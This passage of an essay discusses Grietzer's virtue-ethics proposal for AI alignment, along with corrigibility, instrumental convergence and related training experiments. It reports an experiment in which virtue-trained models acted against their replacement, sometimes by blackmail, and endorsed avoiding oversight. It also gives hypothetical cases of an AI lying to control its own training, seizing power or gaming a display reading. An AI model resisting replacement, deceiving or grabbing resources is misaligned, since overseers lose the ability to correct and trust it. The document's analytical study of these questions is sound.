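He adds what he calls the material efficacy condition. "Mathematical excellence" refers to something real only if the mathematical actions that are best as mathematics are also roughly the best, among mathematical actions, at producing excellent mathematics later. Whether this holds is an empirical question, and there is little evidence that it does. Tao calls a universal notion of mathematical quality a "tentative conjecture", and a famous success can't show how often admired work fails to produce excellent mathematics later. A better test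 would be to have experts rate new papers, then have other experts, who don't know the ratings, judge the work that followed.

Grietzer also uses these causal links to argue about what is valuable for its own sake. If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, he concludes that freedom and its benefits belong to a larger whole that is worth having. Many philosophers would instead suspect that freedom is valuable only as a means to health and comfort. Grietzer thinks his view explains why defenders of quantum physics point to its uses without meaning that the physics has no other value.

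### Doing mathematics and maximising it

Grietzer sums up his view in the formula "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician wants there to be more good mathematics, and tries to bring this about by doing good mathematics. An agent that maximised the total amount of good mathematics would consider any action. If writing a good paper led to five more, while bribing a minister to pay for new posts led to 500, the agent would offer the bribe. Similarly, someone who maximised the amount of friendship in the world might neglect their friends to run an app that introduces strangers.

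When a scientist publishes an idea, others can judge it and reject it if it is mistaken. A scientist who spreads an idea by propaganda or fraud relies entirely on being right. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argued that scientists devoted to maximising truth would have reason to commit fraud.

The total amount of good philosophy may not make sense as a quantity outside the practice of philosophy. If Aristotle's work is among the best philosophy ever written, an agent that maximised good philosophy would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, a question that never arises for a philosopher trying to write a good book.

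Even among mathematical actions, the one that best promotes mathematics may not be the best mathematics. In Grietzer's example, a billionaire promises $100 billion for research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. Grietzer claims only that the two roughly coincide in ordinary circumstances.

His claim that rational people have no goals is an overstatement if it covers finishable goals. A proof has an end condition, and mathematicians want to finish their proofs. He is really arguing against a final goal that would justify everything else an agent does. Mathematics keeps supplying new problems, much like the goal generator in an autotelic agent, but the standard for a good problem also changes as the field develops. Tao thinks mathematicians should continually update and debate that standard, which goes against the assumption that learning can be finished.

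### Where does doing mathematics stop?

Grietzer thinks an AI built to promote mathematics only by doing mathematics would try to influence the future only through excellent mathematical work. But he admits it is hard to say which actions count as part of that work. A human mathematician may pick up a pen, take a bus to the office or buy amphetamines. An AI might open a programming console, search for papers or "harvest Earth for compute".

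He thinks a practice may have natural boundaries, as an organism does, and that these boundaries will be more stable if a separate support practice looks after resources and maintenance. A couples' therapist, for example, works on a relationship without being part of it. Each kind of support would have its own standards. MacIntyre similarly distinguished practices from the institutions that supply their money and status, but warned that institutions tend to corrupt the practices they support.

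Grietzer recognises that support practices don't remove the problem. He asks what would stop an AI therapist that looks after one couple on Mars from stripping Earth of resources to become a better therapist. He answers that it should carry out its practice kindly, honestly and peacefully. The limits on what the agent takes therefore come from these virtues, and much less from the boundaries of mathematics or therapy than it first seems.

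### Promoting honesty honestly

Grietzer calls virtues such as kindness and honesty adverbial practices, because an agent can exercise them in anything it does. His rough rule for choosing actions adds two scores. One depends on how honest the action is. The other, which has a tighter upper limit, depends on how much honesty the agent expects to show later.

In the following example, an action's own honesty is worth up to 10 points, and *n* later honest actions are together worth 3*n*/(*n* + 200) points, which is always less than 3.

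| Action | Honesty now | Later honest actions | Their worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question fully | 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Answer more briefly and keep a log that people can check | 9.5 | 300 | 1.8 | 11.3 |
| Lie to gain control of its own training | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

An agent that maximised the number of honest actions would lie. Under Grietzer's rule, the agent keeps the log, but it would also tell a small lie, rated 8.5 for honesty, if the lie led to a million honest actions. Those actions would add 3 points, the most the rule allows, for a total of 11.5. Lowering the limit to 1 point would rule out the small lie, but the agent would then stop keeping the log too. Grietzer accepts some trade of this kind, and a designer would have to decide how much to allow.

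The same approach applies to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An earlier forum post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, proposes that an AI should "promote corrigibility corrigibly". Such an AI would keep its off switch working, but would not deceive or threaten anyone to do so. By contrast, an AI that maximised its own lifetime corrigibility might seize power to stop people from making it less corrigible. A rule such as "never lie" would be too weak, since a capable AI might obey it literally and still mislead people. Soares had wanted a system with a reason to keep its switch working and no incentive to influence how people use it. Grietzer describes an agent that might come close, but nobody has shown that engineers can build it.

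### What training would have to achieve

In an appendix, Grietzer asks when reinforcement learning could produce such an agent. The designer would reward actions for a quality such as honesty, with a limit on the total reward, and probably use a language model to rate the actions. He lists four conditions:

- Rewarding some honest actions makes the agent honest in new situations.
- If power helps with being honest later, some honest actions also build up enough useful resources to compensate for not seeking power directly. An aspiring actor could become president first and then get good parts, but could also start in a regional theatre and attract better directors by acting well.
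- The agent can keep becoming more capable without becoming less honest, as a kind engineering manager can learn better ways to manage kindly.
- The trained model can help to build a better rater, and the cycle can repeat.

He also expects such values to survive training better than ordinary goals, because each success strengthens the same kind of action. He contrasts this with a government that tries to protect democracy with a secret police force and increases the force's funding whenever it reports an agitator. The police may then become a threat to democracy themselves.

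Some evidence supports the first condition. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained a small language model on responses written to fit one of four constitutions (lists of principles), based on virtue, duty, good consequences or subordination to people. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. Versions trained on only one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment, also became safer on other kinds. Even the least successful version reduced its rate of harmful responses by about 56 percentage points.

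Most versions also came to agree with statements typical of the matching moral theory. This is poor evidence that training can instil virtue in particular, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. Refusing harmful requests is also much easier than promoting honesty by honest means over a long period.

No one has published a test of the whole proposal. On the funding page for his project, *Virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, Grietzer reports that experiments with the researcher Joel Lehman are in progress, but gives no results. Gavin Leech, who helped fund the project, calls it an open question whether current systems are capable enough for such self-sustaining values.

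Another doubt is whether the right values would be natural for a machine. A reader of *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, the newsletter edition of Grietzer's essay, asks what excellence would be for a machine. If it is optimisation, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If it is something else, Grietzer needs to explain why it would resemble human virtue. He could reply that an AI trained on human writing and working among people takes part in human practices, but then its virtues would depend on its training and surroundings.

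### Isn't this a utility function after all?

Any behaviour, including a practice, fits some utility function. Grietzer accepts this, and his own rule for honesty is a sum of two utilities. He therefore defines a consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results) by the kind of utility function they use. Suppose two histories contain the same theorems and differ only in that a mathematician bribed a referee in one of them. A consequentialist mathematician would rate the two histories almost equally, but one devoted to the practice would not.

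This makes the difference a matter of degree, which researchers could measure by offering an agent the same result by different means. It also answers the objection that his view is empty, since most possible agents would not rate the two histories the way he recommends.

A simpler example shows why the inputs to a utility function matter. Suppose an AI has to show a room's temperature on a display and also controls the heating. If its utility function measures only the difference between the temperature and the display, the AI can get a perfect score by heating the room to match a wrong display. An honest AI would change only the display. A utility function could express this preference, but only if it covered the AI's actions as well as the final temperatures.

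### Does a virtue produce behaviour or only describe it?

Consequentialism gives a general way to turn intelligence into action: predict what each action would lead to and choose the one with the best results. In forum discussions of virtue-driven AI, one critic objects that virtue ethics has no comparable method. The critic argues that "loyal" describes what a loyal friend does, but not how the friend works it out. A programmer could write a rule for each situation a loyal friend might face, but the work would grow with the number of situations.

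A defender replies that virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes predicting consequences. The critic accepts that a virtuous agent can make predictions, but still asks how it uses them to choose.

Grietzer's two scores answer that question if something can rate how honest or kind an action is. The difficulty is then getting those ratings right. A language model can rate familiar actions, but the rating matters most for actions unlike any in its training, such as a new way for an AI to acquire computing power. If the model rated this as harmless, the rule would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

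### Would a virtuous AI seek power?

Power and money help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all have reasons to seek them. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. In the forum post *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven AIs*, Matt MacDermott thinks some version of this is surely true of pure consequentialists, and asks whether it is also true of an AI motivated by virtues.

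Some argue that a virtuous agent would have reason to seek power, because more power gives it more opportunities to act well. An AI that valued equality could even take power to enforce it. Others reply that a virtuous agent performs the virtuous action in front of it and does not try to maximise its future virtue. Grietzer's rule is a compromise that gives the agent a limited reason to seek power so that it can act well later. The rest depends on how the rater scores the means.

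In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested the question by training language models with a virtue constitution, a subordinate constitution, or a general "helpful and harmless" one. They asked one set of models whether they agreed with 779 statements about topics like gaining power and avoiding human oversight. At every amount of training, the virtuous models gave the most answers that the researchers counted as risky, and the subordinate models gave the fewest. But the subordinate models were also the most willing to help with harmful requests, such as making weapons.

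Larger models showed the same pattern when they had to act. In one test, a model working as an office assistant learned from staff emails that the organisation planned, for example, to replace it or restrict its tools. The virtuous models acted against such plans more often than the subordinate ones did.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Acting against a decision included blackmail, but also asking for reconsideration, which a good employee might do. Some of the statements were about wishing to become more creative or intelligent, which need not be dangerous. The virtue constitution also included instructions to value autonomy and dignity, so the experiment partly shows that the models learned its contents. The experiment is good evidence that "be virtuous" is an unsafe instruction if virtue includes independence, but it doesn't test an AI trained to promote corrigibility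 corrigibly.

### Should a virtuous AI run an aviation authority?

The forum post *Aligning to Virtues* defends virtues on more practical grounds. It argues that an AI with consequentialist values has a reason to seize power from people who disagree with it, that fixed rules are too rigid, and that an obedient AI will do whatever harm its user asks for. The author would prefer politicians with integrity and kindness, and so prefers AIs with these qualities. The post concedes that virtues give an AI more discretion, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked.

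In the comments, a self-described consequentialist objects that what matters is whether an agent brings about good outcomes. If an AI ran the US aviation authority, this commenter would care whether planes crash, not whether the AI has an admirable character. Another commenter replies that a superintelligent AI whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes and kill everyone able to build one. Both examples are caricatures. A conscientious regulator would care a great deal about crashes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* notes that any plausible moral theory covers consequences, rules and virtues.

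The consequentialist also argues that people agree on the names of virtues but not on how to apply them. Another commenter makes the same point by asking whom one should be kind to and what one should be dutiful to. This is a serious problem for anyone writing the rating instructions. An answer to the aviation question, for instance, would have to specify whether honesty requires the regulator to publish every minor fault.

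A stable character can also be bad, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that whatever makes virtue possible in an AI also makes vice possible. A blood feud seems to fit Grietzer's definition of a practice, because it has standards of honour, and an act of revenge that meets them tends to provoke another. Grietzer grants that some kinds of "anti-excellence" can also sustain themselves, so designers still need a separate way to choose which practices to encourage.

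Finally, the consequentialist expects virtuous AIs to lose to ruthless ones, while the post argues that honest agents can trust one another and so cooperate better. Either could be right, and even a small difference in growth rates would matter over time. If honest agents' resources grew by 5% a year and ruthless agents' by 7%, the ruthless ones would have about 76% more after 30 years from an equal start. Honest agents would need to make up the difference through trust, or people would have to make ruthlessness less profitable.
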